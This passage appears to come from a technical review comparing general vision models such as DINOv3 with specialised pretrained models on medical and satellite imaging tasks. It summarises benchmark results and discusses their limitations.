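The 2018 networks also covered a narrow span, but they were all supervised convolutional networks trained with a common recipe, so little except ImageNet accuracy distinguished their features. In *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022) compared 40 models, including self-supervised ones, and found that the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer performance dropped significantly. Self-supervised networks often transferred better than supervised ones despite lower ImageNet accuracy.

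Nayman and colleagues propose that the missing factor is the diversity of what a network has learned. They group the filters in each layer by similarity and count the groups. If 100 filters form only 20 groups, most of them are near-copies, and the network has fewer distinct features to use on a new task. Multiplying this diversity by ImageNet accuracy gave a score with a rank correlation of up to 0.93 with accuracy after fine-tuning. Some of the 40 models came from the researchers' own training method, which starts with self-supervised learning and adds labels gradually, so the score still needs to be tested on other people's models. *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations* (Islam, 2021) also found that combining self-supervised learning with labels gave more transferable features than labels alone.

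For someone with an unusual dataset, results on other practical datasets may be a better guide than ImageNet accuracy. On five of their six datasets, Fang and colleagues predicted a network's score significantly better from its ImageNet accuracy and its average on the other practical datasets than from ImageNet accuracy alone. For instance, the ranking of networks on cassava leaves followed their average rank on eyes, proteins, skin, animals and satellite images more closely than their ImageNet rank.

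## Medical images: general models against specialised ones

Most of the medical experiments described so far compare ImageNet weights with random ones. Anyone building a medical system in 2026 can also choose between a general model such as DINOv3 and a model pretrained on medical images. Many medical images look nothing like photographs. A CT slice is a grey cross-section of the body, and an electron micrograph of brain tissue shows a tangle of thin dark membranes. Medicine should therefore be one of the fields where pretraining on specialised images helps most.

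### Frozen DINOv3 on eight kinds of medical image

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, tested how far DINOv3 gets without any medical pretraining. They first released the study in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They used the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, left out the one with 6.7 billion weights, and kept every pretrained weight frozen. Only a small component on top learned from the medical data:

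- For X-rays and endoscopy pictures, it was usually a linear layer.
- For CT scans, DINOv3 processed each slice separately, and a linear layer classified the average of the slices' features.
- Pathology slides are scans of stained tissue, far too large to process whole. The researchers cut them into tiles of 224 × 224 pixels, and a small network learned how much weight to give each tile.
- For outlining organs, tumours or neurons, a small decoder turned the features into a label for every pixel.

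The table shows some of the results, with the best score from any size of DINOv3. Dice measures how well two outlines match. It is twice the area they share, divided by the sum of their areas.

| Images | Task and score | DINOv3 | Rival | What the rival is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14 findings (AUC) | 0.787 | 0.777 | BiomedCLIP, pretrained on medical images with captions |
| Chest X-rays | Pneumonia (AUC) | 0.871 | 0.883 | BiomedCLIP |
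| CT scans | 18 findings (AUC) | 0.798 | 0.731 | CT-CLIP, pretrained on CT scans with reports |
| Endoscopy | Outlining surgical instruments (intersection over union, %) | 92.2 | 90.2 | SAM 2, a general outlining model given a box as a hint |
| Endoscopy | 11 kinds of picture from a swallowed camera (accuracy, %) | 77.7 | 99.3 | A network trained for the task |
| Heart MRI | Aligning two phases of a heartbeat (Dice, %) | 75.9 | 75.7 | Anatomix, another source of features for alignment |
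| Pathology slides | Breast cancer in lymph nodes (AUC) | 0.840 | 0.965 | UNI, pretrained on pathology slides |
| PET with CT | Outlining tumours in the whole body (Dice, %) | 14.5 | 62.5 | A network trained for the task |
| Electron microscopy | Separating neurons (error, lower is better) | 1.78 | 0.57 | A network trained for the task |

On chest X-rays, DINOv3 and BiomedCLIP each lead by about 0.01 in some comparisons, so they are roughly tied. On CT, DINOv3 leads CT-CLIP by a larger margin. Both medical models are fairly weak competitors, though. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million images and captions from research articles across all of medicine, and CT-CLIP on only about 50,000 samples. The benchmark included no model pretrained mainly on chest X-rays.

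DINOv3 did less well at outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans. Liu and colleagues compared it on the ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon with nnU-Net, a convolutional network that adjusts its settings to each dataset and trains from random weights. nnU-Net scored higher on all ten, by 2.7 to 3.8 points of Dice on five of the six CT tasks and by 8.8 to 12.1 on the liver task and the four MRI tasks. The comparison favours nnU-Net, because all of its weights were trained, whereas only the small decoder on top of DINOv3 was.

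### Larger models

Larger versions of DINOv3 did not reliably do better. On the 14 X-ray findings, the large version's AUC was less than 0.01 higher than the small version's, and AUC fell when images were larger than 512 × 512 pixels. The small version scored higher than the base version on lymph node slides (0.840 against 0.805), and the base version scored higher than the large one on CT findings (0.798 against 0.791).

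Electron microscopy was an exception. The error on one set of fly neurons was 3.94 with the small version, 3.54 with the base one and 1.78 with the large one, and it also fell with each increase in size on all the other neuron sets. Liu and colleagues describe every version's error as ten times that of earlier methods, which is about right for the small version, but the large version's error was only three to five times as high. A still larger model might do better, and the one Siméoni and colleagues used for their main results has more than 20 times as many weights as the large version.

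### Why DINOv3 fails on slides, neurons and PET

Liu and colleagues suggest that the failures come from DINOv3's training images. Photographs from Instagram mostly show objects, so the network learned to respond to structures and shapes. These also matter in X-rays, CT scans and endoscopy, where disease often changes the shape of large structures. A pathologist depends more on the texture of tissue and the look of single cells. Neurons in electron micrographs have boundaries too fine for these features to capture. PET scans show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, which can have little to do with anatomy.

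This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the benchmark does not test it. A test would keep the network and training method the same and change only the pretraining images. Liu and colleagues tested one family of general models, always frozen, and list both as limitations. Their results leave room for other explanations:

- **Patch size.** DINOv3 computes one set of features for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and a membrane may be much thinner than that. A small decoder may be unable to recover the exact boundary whatever images the network learned from.
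- **Training of the decoder.** From CT alone, all three versions scored a Dice of zero on both PET/CT datasets. In at least some of these runs the decoder labelled the whole scan as background. That can happen when tumours fill a tiny part of a scan, even if the features are useful.
- **The dataset.** With PET and CT together, the small version reached 40.1 on head and neck tumours. The networks trained for that task ranged from 30.0 to 55.9, so this result is poor but not a collapse.

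The pathology slides provide better evidence for the hypothesis. UNI is also a vision transformer, trained with DINOv2's method, which is similar to DINOv3's, but on more than 100 million tiles from pathology slides. It had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.840 for DINOv3. UNI was also larger than either version of DINOv3 tested, so the images are not the only difference. An old ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights scored 0.842, so training on 1.7 billion everyday images gave no advantage here over training on 1.28 million.

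Colour does not explain the pattern either. In *Transfer or Self-Supervised?*, Zhao, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2024) found that ImageNet transfer worked better on colour medical images and self-supervised pretraining worked better on greyscale ones. DINOv3, however, did well on grey X-rays and CT scans and badly on pink and purple tissue slides.

Pretrained weights can still be a useful starting point when their frozen features fail. *NeuroSeg Meets DINOv3* (Cheng, Zhao and Cai, 2026) turns DINOv3's two-dimensional filters into three-dimensional ones to trace neurons in volume images, and adds a training penalty for breaks in a neuron's branches.

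### MedDINOv3: continued pretraining on CT

MedDINOv3 is a direct test of whether a general model gains from further training on medical images. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MEDDINOV3*, started from the base version of DINOv3 and continued its self-supervised training on 3.87 million CT slices from 16 public datasets. They did this in three stages:

1. The network trained for 100,000 steps with the objectives of DINOv2, which match crops of the same image and predict hidden patches.
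2. They added Gram anchoring, the DINOv3 technique that keeps the similarities between patches stable.
3. They trained for another 10,000 steps on larger images.

They then trained the network to outline organs and tumours, using labelled scans from four datasets. The table gives Dice scores in percent. DINO U-Net, another recent design, keeps a DINOv3 backbone frozen.

| Dataset | What the network outlines | nnU-Net | DINO U-Net | MedDINOv3 |
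|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS22 | 15 abdominal organs | 84.81 | 80.90 | 87.38 |
| BTCV | 13 abdominal organs | 73.30 | 66.88 | 78.79 |
| KiTS23 | Kidneys, tumours and cysts | 69.15 | 59.77 | 70.68 |
| LiTS | Liver and tumours | 75.00 | 72.89 | 75.28 |

MedDINOv3 beat nnU-Net by 2.6 points on AMOS22 and 5.49 on BTCV. The two networks scored about the same on the two tumour datasets. On a second score, which measures how closely the boundaries agree, nnU-Net was ahead on kidney tumours (64.85 against 62.67) and the two were level on liver tumours.

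These gains need some caution. To save computation, Li and colleagues used a single split of each dataset, with 80% of the scans for training and 20% for testing, instead of the usual five. BTCV has only 50 scans, so the 5.49-point lead on that dataset was measured on about ten. The CT collection used for pretraining also includes all four test datasets, so the network may have trained on the test scans, though without their labels. The comparison covers only methods that work on two-dimensional slices, so it does not show how the network performs against a three-dimensional nnU-Net.

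To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers added one change at a time and measured Dice on AMOS22:

| Change | Dice (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base-size transformer with random weights | 78.39 | |
| Start from DINOv3 weights | 81.35 | +2.96 |
| Give the decoder features from four layers instead of one | 83.45 | +2.10 |
| Use images of 896 × 896 pixels instead of 640 × 640 | 85.51 | +2.06 |
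| Continue pretraining on CT | 86.58 | +1.07 |
| Add Gram anchoring | 86.54 | −0.04 |
| Continue pretraining on larger CT images | 87.38 | +0.84 |

Of the 9-point gain over a plain transformer, changes to the design and image size account for 4.2 points, general pretraining for 3.0 and CT pretraining for 1.9. The network already scored 0.7 points above nnU-Net before any CT pretraining, so CT pretraining accounts for most of its final lead over nnU-Net. This breakdown covers only AMOS22, so it is unclear how much CT pretraining contributed to the larger gain on BTCV.

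The 1.9-point gain is some support for the strong version of the adaptation view, because it remained after both networks had trained on the same labelled scans. But in Stillwagon's cell study, continued pretraining added almost nothing. CT slices are probably rarer than cell pictures in web-scale collections, which could explain the difference. The gain was also measured on only one split and could shrink with repeated runs.

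### Pathology slides

Specialised models are most advanced in pathology. Hospitals scan huge numbers of slides, and one slide can provide hundreds or thousands of tiles. Virchow2, a pathology model, was trained on 1.7 billion tiles from 3.1 million slides, which gives it about as many training images as DINOv3. The groups that build such models usually publish comparisons that favour their own, so independent benchmarks are more useful.

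*CellPath-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 frozen networks, of which 28 had been trained on pathology images and two were versions of DINOv3. The task was to identify the type of each cell in 25 tissue sections from 11 organs, about 7 million cells in all. The labels came from measurements of gene activity in the same cells, so they did not depend on a pathologist's judgement of the picture. The researchers took each network's features at the position of each cell's nucleus and fitted a linear probe to them.

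The table gives F1 scores for seven of the networks, in percent and averaged over nine cell types. In the "same section" test, the probe learned from one region of a section and classified cells elsewhere in it. In the "new organ" test, it learned only from other organs.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Pretraining images | Same section | New organ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-1 | 1,100 | 1 million slides | 36.7 | 23.7 |
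| UNI2 | 632 | 350,000 slides | 36.4 | 23.7 |
| UNI | 304 | 100,000 slides | 34.7 | 22.6 |
| DINOv3 (large) | 300 | 1.7 billion everyday images | 30.4 | 18.4 |
| Phikon | 86 | 6,000 slides | 33.8 | 20.8 |
| DINOv3 (base) | 86 | 1.7 billion everyday images | 30.3 | 17.4 |
| PLIP | 87 | 208,000 pathology images with captions | 29.7 | 18.0 |

All the scores are low, partly because the average counts rare cell types as much as common ones. In comparisons between models of equal size, UNI beat the large DINOv3 by 4.3 points and Phikon beat the base version by 3.5. Phikon trained on about 43 million tiles, compared with DINOv3's 1.7 billion images, so scale can't explain the pathology models' advantage. Training on medical images does not guarantee better features, however, since PLIP also trained on pathology images and was no better than DINOv3.

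In *THUNDER*, Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap across 16 datasets of tissue tiles. They tested 23 frozen networks, classifying each tile by its nearest neighbours in feature space and, separately, with a linear probe. UNI2 had the highest average F1 with both methods, at 81.7 and 83.9 respectively, while the large DINOv2 network scored 69.6 and 75.3. DINOv2's gap to UNI2 shrank from 12.1 points to 8.6 with the linear probe, which can learn which features to use, so some of the relevant information was present in DINOv2's features but not prominent.

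Other studies also favour specialised models. *Semi-supervised learning for automated perineural invasion detection*, which looked for cancer growing along nerves, found that the pathology models UNI (F1 0.826) and Virchow2 (F1 0.740) both beat convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. A benchmark by Campanella and colleagues, summarised in *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models for Automated Detection*, found that newer pathology models generally beat ImageNet ones and that model size mattered little. *A comprehensive evaluation of histopathology foundation models for ovarian cancer subtype classification* compared three ImageNet networks with 14 pathology models, and the best classifier used a pathology model, H-Optimus-0.

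Choosing among the specialised models is harder. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas et al., 2025) tested 19 of them on slides from 6,818 patients in hospital collections that none of the models had trained on. Averaged over 31 tasks, such as predicting a tumour's mutations, the models' AUCs ranged only from 0.64 to 0.71. CONCH, which learned from 1.17 million images with captions, tied for first place with Virchow2, which learned from 3.1 million slides. BiomedCLIP, which learned from 15 million images from all of medicine, scored 0.66. Neidlinger and colleagues concluded that the variety of the pretraining data matters more than the amount, although most of their correlations were not statistically significant.

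Nearly all these scores come from frozen networks, and adapting the features can change them. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training pathology models to recognise dividing cells, which pathologists count to judge how aggressive a tumour is. One was linear probes, and the other was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to the attention layers. LoRA did better, and with 10% of the training images it nearly matched its results with all of them. Ordinary networks trained in full on the same task were still competitive. In a small test by Marza and colleagues, LoRA changed the F1 of six pathology models by between −1.3 and +7.6 points compared with linear probes.

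These benchmarks show that pathology models have better features for slides than general models do. None of them fine-tuned a general model and a pathology model of the same size on the same slides, so they can't show how much of that lead would remain after full fine-tuning.

### Satellite images and the back of the eye

In *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models*, Budimir, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test needed to check Liu's hypothesis, though on eye images. They compared two versions of DINOv3 with the same large architecture, one pretrained on 1.689 billion everyday images and the other on 493 million satellite images. They suspected that the satellite version would do better, because rivers and roads, like blood vessels, are thin, branching lines on a textured background.

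They froze both networks and trained small classifiers on top. They also tested two versions of RETFound, a model pretrained on images of the retina. One started from DINOv3's weights and continued training on 904,000 retinal photographs. The table shows some of the results. Scores are Dice in percent, except in the last row, which gives accuracy. The last column gives the score of the better RETFound version, where the researchers tested it.

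| Images | Task | Everyday images | Satellite images | RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Outlining lesions and the optic disc | 45.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
| Retinal photographs | Outlining vessels | 60.6 | 60.5 | 57.0 |
| Wide-field photographs | Outlining bleeding | 37.3 | 42.5 | not tested |
| Wide-field photographs | Outlining vessels | 46.4 | 47.9 | not tested |
| Close-up scans of capillaries | Outlining capillaries | 56.1 | 60.2 | not tested |
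| Cross-sections of the retina | Grading swelling | 86.2 | 83.9 | 88.9 |

Pretraining on satellite images worked better than pretraining on everyday images for most tasks using face-on views of the retina, despite using less than a third as many images. On cross-sections, the satellite model outlined all eight layers of the retina better, but the everyday-image model did better on three of five kinds of lesion, and RETFound was best at grading swelling.

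Budimir and colleagues infer that a good match between pretraining and target images can matter more than the number of images. Satellite and eye images show different subjects but share local structure, such as long, thin lines and small spots scattered over a wide area. This fits Liu's idea that a network learns too little about fine detail from everyday photographs.

The evidence for the vessel explanation is less consistent. The largest gain was on bleeding, and the two models tied on one of the main vessel datasets. The satellite model outlined the layers of the retina better, though they don't branch. The researchers did not test whether the advantage disappeared without rivers and roads in the pretraining set. Some test sets were also tiny, with 14 capillary images in one and about five wide-field vessel images in another.

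Continued pretraining can damage the features a task needs, even when the images come from the right domain. The version of RETFound that started from DINOv3 trained on almost a million retinal images, yet it scored lower than DINOv3 itself at outlining lesions (42.4 against 45.7) and vessels (54.6 against 60.6). RETFound was designed for classifying disease, and its training left out Gram anchoring and the final stage with larger images. In MedDINOv3, that final stage added 0.84 points and Gram anchoring added nothing, so the lack of larger images is the more likely cause.

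### Which images favour which kind of model

Specialised models clearly outperform general ones on pathology slides, at least with frozen features. Several independent groups found the same gap, and it holds between networks of equal size. A good starting point for a slide classifier is a recent pathology model, chosen by comparing two or three on the task.

For chest X-rays, the benchmark results give no reason to prefer BiomedCLIP to DINOv3, but a model trained on a large collection of X-rays might beat both. For CT, a general model with further training on CT is the better choice, by a modest margin. There is less evidence on MRI. Frozen DINOv3 matched other methods at aligning heart scans but was well behind nnU-Net at outlining organs, and none of these studies compared it with a model pretrained on MRI.

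For endoscopy and eye images, whether general or specialised models do better depends on the task. General models are good at outlining surgical instruments, which are solid objects with clear edges, but specialised networks are far better at classifying images from a swallowed capsule camera. In eye imaging, DINOv3, a general model, outlined vessels and lesions in photographs better than the specialised RETFound, but RETFound was better at grading swelling in cross-sections.

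The networks that beat DINOv3 on PET and electron microscopy had learned the task directly from labelled scans. These results don't yet support the common claim that each field needs its own pretrained model. For now, the sensible choice for both is a network trained on the task itself.

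## Satellite images: general models against specialised ones

Specialised models ought to do well on satellite images. Satellites record the Earth continuously, so there are hundreds of millions of unlabelled images to pretrain on, while labels are scarce because labelling often takes expert knowledge. The images also differ from everyday photographs in several ways:

- A satellite looks down from above, so objects have no natural upright position and often appear small and densely packed.
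- Each pixel covers a set area of ground. At 0.6 metres per pixel, a car is about eight pixels long, and at 10 metres per pixel it is smaller than one pixel.
- Many satellites record light that ordinary cameras do not, such as near infrared, and some use radar.
- The same kind of place looks different depending on the region, the season and the haze in the air.

Researchers have built dozens of satellite models on this reasoning. The evidence for them is fairly good for infrared bands but much weaker for colour images.

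### The same training on photographs and on satellite tiles

Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*, kept the training method fixed and changed the images. They took a base-size vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet with iBOT, a self-supervised student-and-teacher method like DINOv3's. They then used iBOT to train the same design on 2.1 million tiles cut from MillionAID, a collection of overhead images from various satellites.

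They fine-tuned both networks on four datasets of colour images. In RESISC45 and UC Merced, the network names the type of scene, such as an airport or a tennis court. In LEVIR-CD and CDD, it compares two images of the same place from different times and marks what has changed, such as new buildings.

People usually label sharp images, but many systems must later work on blurrier ones from public satellites. To imitate this, Vanyan and colleagues shrank the test images to a half, a quarter or an eighth of their width and enlarged them again, which removes detail. For change detection, they did this only to the second image of each pair. The table gives accuracy for scene classification and F1 for change detection, in percent, with the spread between runs at the lower resolutions.

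| Test set | Pretraining images | Full resolution | One quarter | One eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEVIR-CD | ImageNet | 90.7 | 40.2 ± 12.0 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| LEVIR-CD | Satellite | 90.6 | 50.4 ± 15.1 | 2.0 ± 1.0 |
| CDD | ImageNet | 97.3 | 89.7 ± 0.2 | 76.9 ± 0.4 |
| CDD | Satellite | 97.4 | 91.4 ± 0.6 | 79.2 ± 0.9 |
| UC Merced | ImageNet | 98.6 | 91.0 ± 2.7 | 61.3 ± 7.7 |
| UC Merced | Satellite | 98.7 | 84.3 ± 4.3 | 46.0 ± 8.3 |

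At full resolution, the networks pretrained on ImageNet and on satellite images perform about equally on all three datasets, scoring 93.8 and 93.4 respectively on RESISC45. At lower resolution, satellite pretraining has a small but clear lead on CDD. ImageNet pretraining seems better on UC Merced, though the scores vary a lot between runs. On LEVIR-CD at a quarter of the resolution, the 10-point gap is smaller than the spread between runs.

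Using blurred images in fine-tuning affected scores far more than the choice of pretraining images did. When Vanyan and colleagues also shrank and enlarged the fine-tuning images, the satellite network's score at one eighth of the resolution rose from below 8 to above 86 on LEVIR-CD, and from 46 or less to above 91 on UC Merced. Scores at full resolution fell by at most about three points. Shrinking and enlarging the pretraining images did not help. The fine-tuning images had the same kind of blur as the test images, so the gain would probably be smaller on real low-resolution images.

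With a linear probe on frozen features, satellite pretraining did better at full resolution, scoring 94.6% against 91.7% on RESISC45 and 99.5% against 98.0% on UC Merced. At one eighth of the resolution, ImageNet pretraining was well ahead, with 40.2% against 25.1% on RESISC45 and 61.4% against 31.3% on UC Merced. Fine-tuning therefore removed an advantage that the satellite features had at full resolution.

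Freezing the satellite network did not consistently protect it from blur either. At a quarter of the resolution, the frozen version scored higher than the fine-tuned one on RESISC45 (66.5 against 47.4) but lower on UC Merced (75.7 against 84.3). On LEVIR-CD, the fine-tuned version scored higher at full resolution (90.6 against 84.4), but the low-resolution scores varied too much to show which was better.

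Vanyan and colleagues also tested some published models. SatlasPretrain, trained on labelled satellite images, reached 96.1% on RESISC45 after fine-tuning, 2.3 points above the ImageNet network. With a linear probe, it reached only 72.8%. It also has a different network design. The base-size DINOv2 kept 97.3% accuracy on UC Merced at one eighth of the resolution, but did worse than both iBOT networks on CDD.

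Vanyan and colleagues concluded that satellite pretraining brought no consistent benefit for networks with fewer than 100 million weights. Their satellite collection was small by current standards, so a larger one might have given a different result.

### Five satellite models and their general counterparts

*Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar, November 2026) compared five published satellite models, each with a general model of the same design and a similar training method. All the networks stayed frozen, and linear probes were trained on 10% of the images in each of five colour datasets. The table shows the satellite model's accuracy minus the general model's, in percentage points, averaged over six random splits.

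| Satellite model | General counterpart | PatternNet | RSICD | EuroSAT | UC Merced | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatDINO | DINO | +0.3 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Scale-MAE | MAE | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| RemoteCLIP | CLIP | +0.4 | not comparable | +1.5 | not comparable | +1.7 |
| SatMAE | MAE | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −8.8 | −6.5 |
| DINOv3, satellite version | DINOv3 | −1.9 | −13.3 | −1.6 | −22.5 | −12.4 |

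RemoteCLIP started from CLIP's weights and continued pretraining on captioned satellite images. Its gains are modest. Its pretraining data included images from RSICD and UC Merced, so Agrawal and colleagues left its results on those datasets out of the comparison.

Scale-MAE and SatMAE are the same size, build on MAE and were trained on the same satellite images. But Scale-MAE did better than the ordinary MAE on four of five datasets, while SatMAE did worse on all five. The most visible difference is that Scale-MAE's training accounts for how much ground a pixel covers. An engineer can therefore infer little about the quality of a model's features just from knowing it was trained on satellite images.

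The gaps were widest for man-made structures. On RESISC45, DINOv3's satellite version lost 33 to 35 points on basketball courts, tennis courts and palaces, while RemoteCLIP gained 13 on tennis courts. Forests, deserts and lakes changed much less. The gaps also shrank as the number of labels grew. On UC Merced, DINOv3's satellite version was 46.1 points behind with one labelled image per class and 8.0 behind when the probe was trained on half the dataset.

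### The two versions of DINOv3

DINOv3 provides the largest test of satellite pretraining. Meta trained the satellite version with almost the same recipe as the general one, on 493 million colour images at 0.6 metres per pixel. In tests by Budimir and colleagues, the satellite version outlined bleeding in eye photographs better than the general one. The table shows some of Meta's own results for the two largest networks, each with 6.7 billion weights. Both networks stayed frozen, and only the parts added on top learned from labels.

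| Task | Score | General version | Satellite version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree height in France | Mean error in metres (lower is better) | 2.17 | 2.02 |
| Causes of deforestation | Accuracy (%) | 57.9 | 62.3 |
| Land use (EuroSAT) | Accuracy (%) | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| Land cover (LoveDA) | Mean intersection over union | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Outlining objects (iSAID) | Mean intersection over union | 71.4 | 64.8 |
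| Detecting objects (DIOR) | Mean AP | 80.5 | 76.6 |

The satellite version is better at estimating the height of trees and identifying why a forest disappeared. Meta suggests that height estimation depends on regularities of the satellite sensor, which a network can learn only from satellite images. The general version is better at recognising and outlining objects, and everyday photographs are good training for those tasks.

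Both versions did better on average than two earlier satellite models, Prithvi-v2 and DOFA, even though those models used more bands and Meta's networks used only colour. But Prithvi-v2 and DOFA are much smaller, so the satellite DINOv3 with about 300 million weights is a fairer comparison. It still led on segmentation, with a mean score of 74.5 against 72.8 for Prithvi-v2 and 68.3 for DOFA, and was level with both on classification.

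*FROST* (Park, June 2026) found a much wider gap between the two versions. Park designed a system that outlines a class, such as buildings, after a person has marked it in a single image. The system compares the frozen features of each patch in a new image with those of the marked patches and of the background, without changing any weights. Park tested the system with features from different networks, running each on five datasets of aerial, satellite and drone images.

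The mean score was 49.7 with the large general DINOv3 and 35.4 with the satellite version of the same size. For the networks with 6.7 billion weights, the scores were 50.3 and 35.9. The general version scored higher on every dataset at both sizes. Park had chosen the system's settings using the general version, which may have put the satellite version at a disadvantage, but this probably doesn't explain the whole 14-point gap.

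The gap nearly closes when a decoder learns from all the labels. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, ran 100 models through one shared test procedure. On their 14 segmentation datasets, the large general DINOv3 and its satellite version ranked first and second, with mean scores of 64.5 and 64.2. LoveDA appears in all three sets of tests:

| Test on LoveDA | Network | General version | Satellite version |
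|---|---|---|---|
| One marked image, no training (Park) | Large | 44.8 | 37.9 |
| Decoder trained on the labels (Lehmann and colleagues) | Large | 52.7 | 51.2 |
| Decoder trained on the labels (Meta) | 6.7 billion weights | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The satellite features evidently contain most of the information needed to map land cover, but extracting it requires labels. Agrawal and colleagues found something similar for whole images. The satellite version's single summary vector for an image performed poorly. Averaging the features of all the image's patches instead raised accuracy on UC Merced from 72.7% to 84.9%, which was still more than 10 points below the general version.

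### Searching for similar images

Image retrieval also tests frozen features, without a classifier on top. *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval* (Park, Seo and Choi, 2026) compares satellite and general models on three image collections. It tests satellite models pretrained on the collection being searched and satellite models pretrained only on the other collections. The table gives the best F1 score for each kind of model, in percent.

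| Images | Satellite models, same collection | Satellite models, other collections | General models | DINOv3, satellite version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-14K, radar | 76.38 | 58.42 | 62.52 | 62.01 |
| BEN-14K, several bands | 78.71 | 60.38 | 72.04 | 68.05 |
| FMoW, colour | 73.53 | 57.84 | 78.62 | 50.33 |
| FMoW, several bands | 75.87 | 59.73 | 71.35 | 66.82 |

When the satellite models had been pretrained on the collection the test images came from, the best of them beat the general models on everything except colour images. Satellite models pretrained on other collections scored 15 to 18 points lower, and all three general models beat every one of them on all four sets of images. The second result applies to most users, since their images rarely come from the collection a model was pretrained on.

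Park and colleagues conclude that general models transfer more steadily between scenes. The evidence is indirect, because a general model has only one score per collection and no familiar satellite collection against which to measure a drop. There is also some doubt about which weights they used, because they describe their DINOv2 and DINOv3 networks as pretrained on ImageNet-1k, whereas Meta trained both on far larger collections.

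### Bands that photographs lack

The argument for specialised models is strongest for bands that ordinary cameras do not record. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites measure near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, and shortwave infrared, which water absorbs. A general model has never learned to use either. The table shows the effect in Lehmann and colleagues' results, which compare the general DINOv3 with OlmoEarth, a model trained on images from several satellite sensors, by mean intersection over union.

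| Task | Images | DINOv3 | OlmoEarth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Sentinel-2, several bands | 76.3 | 88.8 |
| Burn scars | Landsat and Sentinel-2, several bands | 89.7 | 92.4 |
| Floods | Sentinel-1 radar | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Land cover (LoveDA) | High-resolution colour | 52.7 | 43.4 |
| Land cover (FLAIR#2) | High-resolution aerial | 56.3 | 45.7 |

On Sentinel-2 flood images, several satellite models scored between 86 and 89, while the leading general models scored between 72 and 78. On detailed colour and aerial images, DINOv3 was ahead by nine points or more. Specialised models do not always do better on unfamiliar sensors, however. On two datasets of high-resolution radar images, DINOv3 beat OlmoEarth by 2.6 and 6.7 points, so fine spatial detail may matter as much as the sensor.

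*GEO-Bench-2* (2025), another benchmark, gives similar results for full fine-tuning. Satellite models consistently beat a ResNet-50 but not larger networks pretrained on photographs, such as ConvNeXt, particularly on high-resolution colour images.

In *GeoCrossBench*, Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models perform when the bands change between training and test images. They compared eight satellite models, five general models and their own new satellite model, χViT, on ten datasets. Each dataset combines ten Sentinel-2 bands with two Sentinel-1 radar channels. The table shows average scores for some of the models when training and test images have the same bands.

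| Model | Kind | Colour, frozen | Ten bands, frozen | Colour, fine-tuned | Ten bands, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | General | 56.88 | 55.22 | 60.53 | 61.45 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | General | 53.69 | 50.47 | 57.63 | 60.37 |
| Panopticon | Satellite | 57.02 | 61.83 | 58.66 | 61.39 |
| DOFA | Satellite | 54.64 | 56.24 | 59.64 | 62.96 |

With frozen weights and ten bands, the satellite model Panopticon scores 6.6 points higher than DINOv2, a general model, but after fine-tuning the two are level. Part of the reason is how general models take in extra bands. Their first layer is built for red, green and blue, so Tamazyan and colleagues averaged the weights for those three colours and used the result for every band. A frozen general model therefore receives, in effect, a single grey image that averages all ten bands. Fine-tuning lets the first layer learn to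 treat the bands differently, and DINOv2 then comes within 1.5 points of DOFA, the best satellite model in this test.

Tamazyan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on some bands and tested them on others. All models did badly when the training and test bands did not overlap, with average scores below 23. Frozen Panopticon (22.75) and χViT (22.59) did best, but frozen DINOv2 came fourth with 21.66. The vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet had the highest average across all settings, at 45.27, compared with 45.12 for Panopticon and 44.97 for χViT. The differences among the top six models, three of them general, were not statistically significant.

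Even so, satellite pretraining can teach networks useful radar features, though a classifier needs radar labels to use them. On a dataset with 17 classes of urban and rural land, linear probes trained on optical images scored about 6% on radar images, close to chance. Probes trained on labelled radar images reached 35% with three of the satellite models.

### Pretraining size and test settings

The size of the general model's training set explains part of the disagreement. SatDINO beat DINO, which was trained only on ImageNet-1k, while DINOv3's satellite version did worse than a general version trained on web-scale data. Park and colleagues note that web collections may already contain aerial views, roads, harbours and fields, so a specialised model would have less to add. But SatMAE did worse than an MAE trained on ImageNet-1k alone, so size cannot be the only factor.

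Test settings can also change the result. Lehmann and colleagues found that changing how pixel values were scaled shifted scores by up to 37.5 points. They also cite an audit of 152 papers on satellite models, which found 47 cases where papers reported scores at least five points apart for the same model, benchmark and protocol. A lead of a point or two between scores from different papers therefore means little. Even under the shared procedure, the confidence intervals of two of the ten best classification models overlapped on a given dataset 73% of the time.

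For detailed colour images, the general DINOv3 is a sensible first choice. For floods or burn scars in Sentinel-2 images, a model trained on several bands is likely to be better. Agrawal and colleagues recommend testing the candidates on a small labelled sample. As a shortcut that needs no training, they suggest the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each image's features are to its own class than to the nearest other class. On four of their five datasets, this score ranked the 14 frozen networks almost exactly as nearest-neighbour accuracy did, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, even when they computed it from as few as 210 labelled images.

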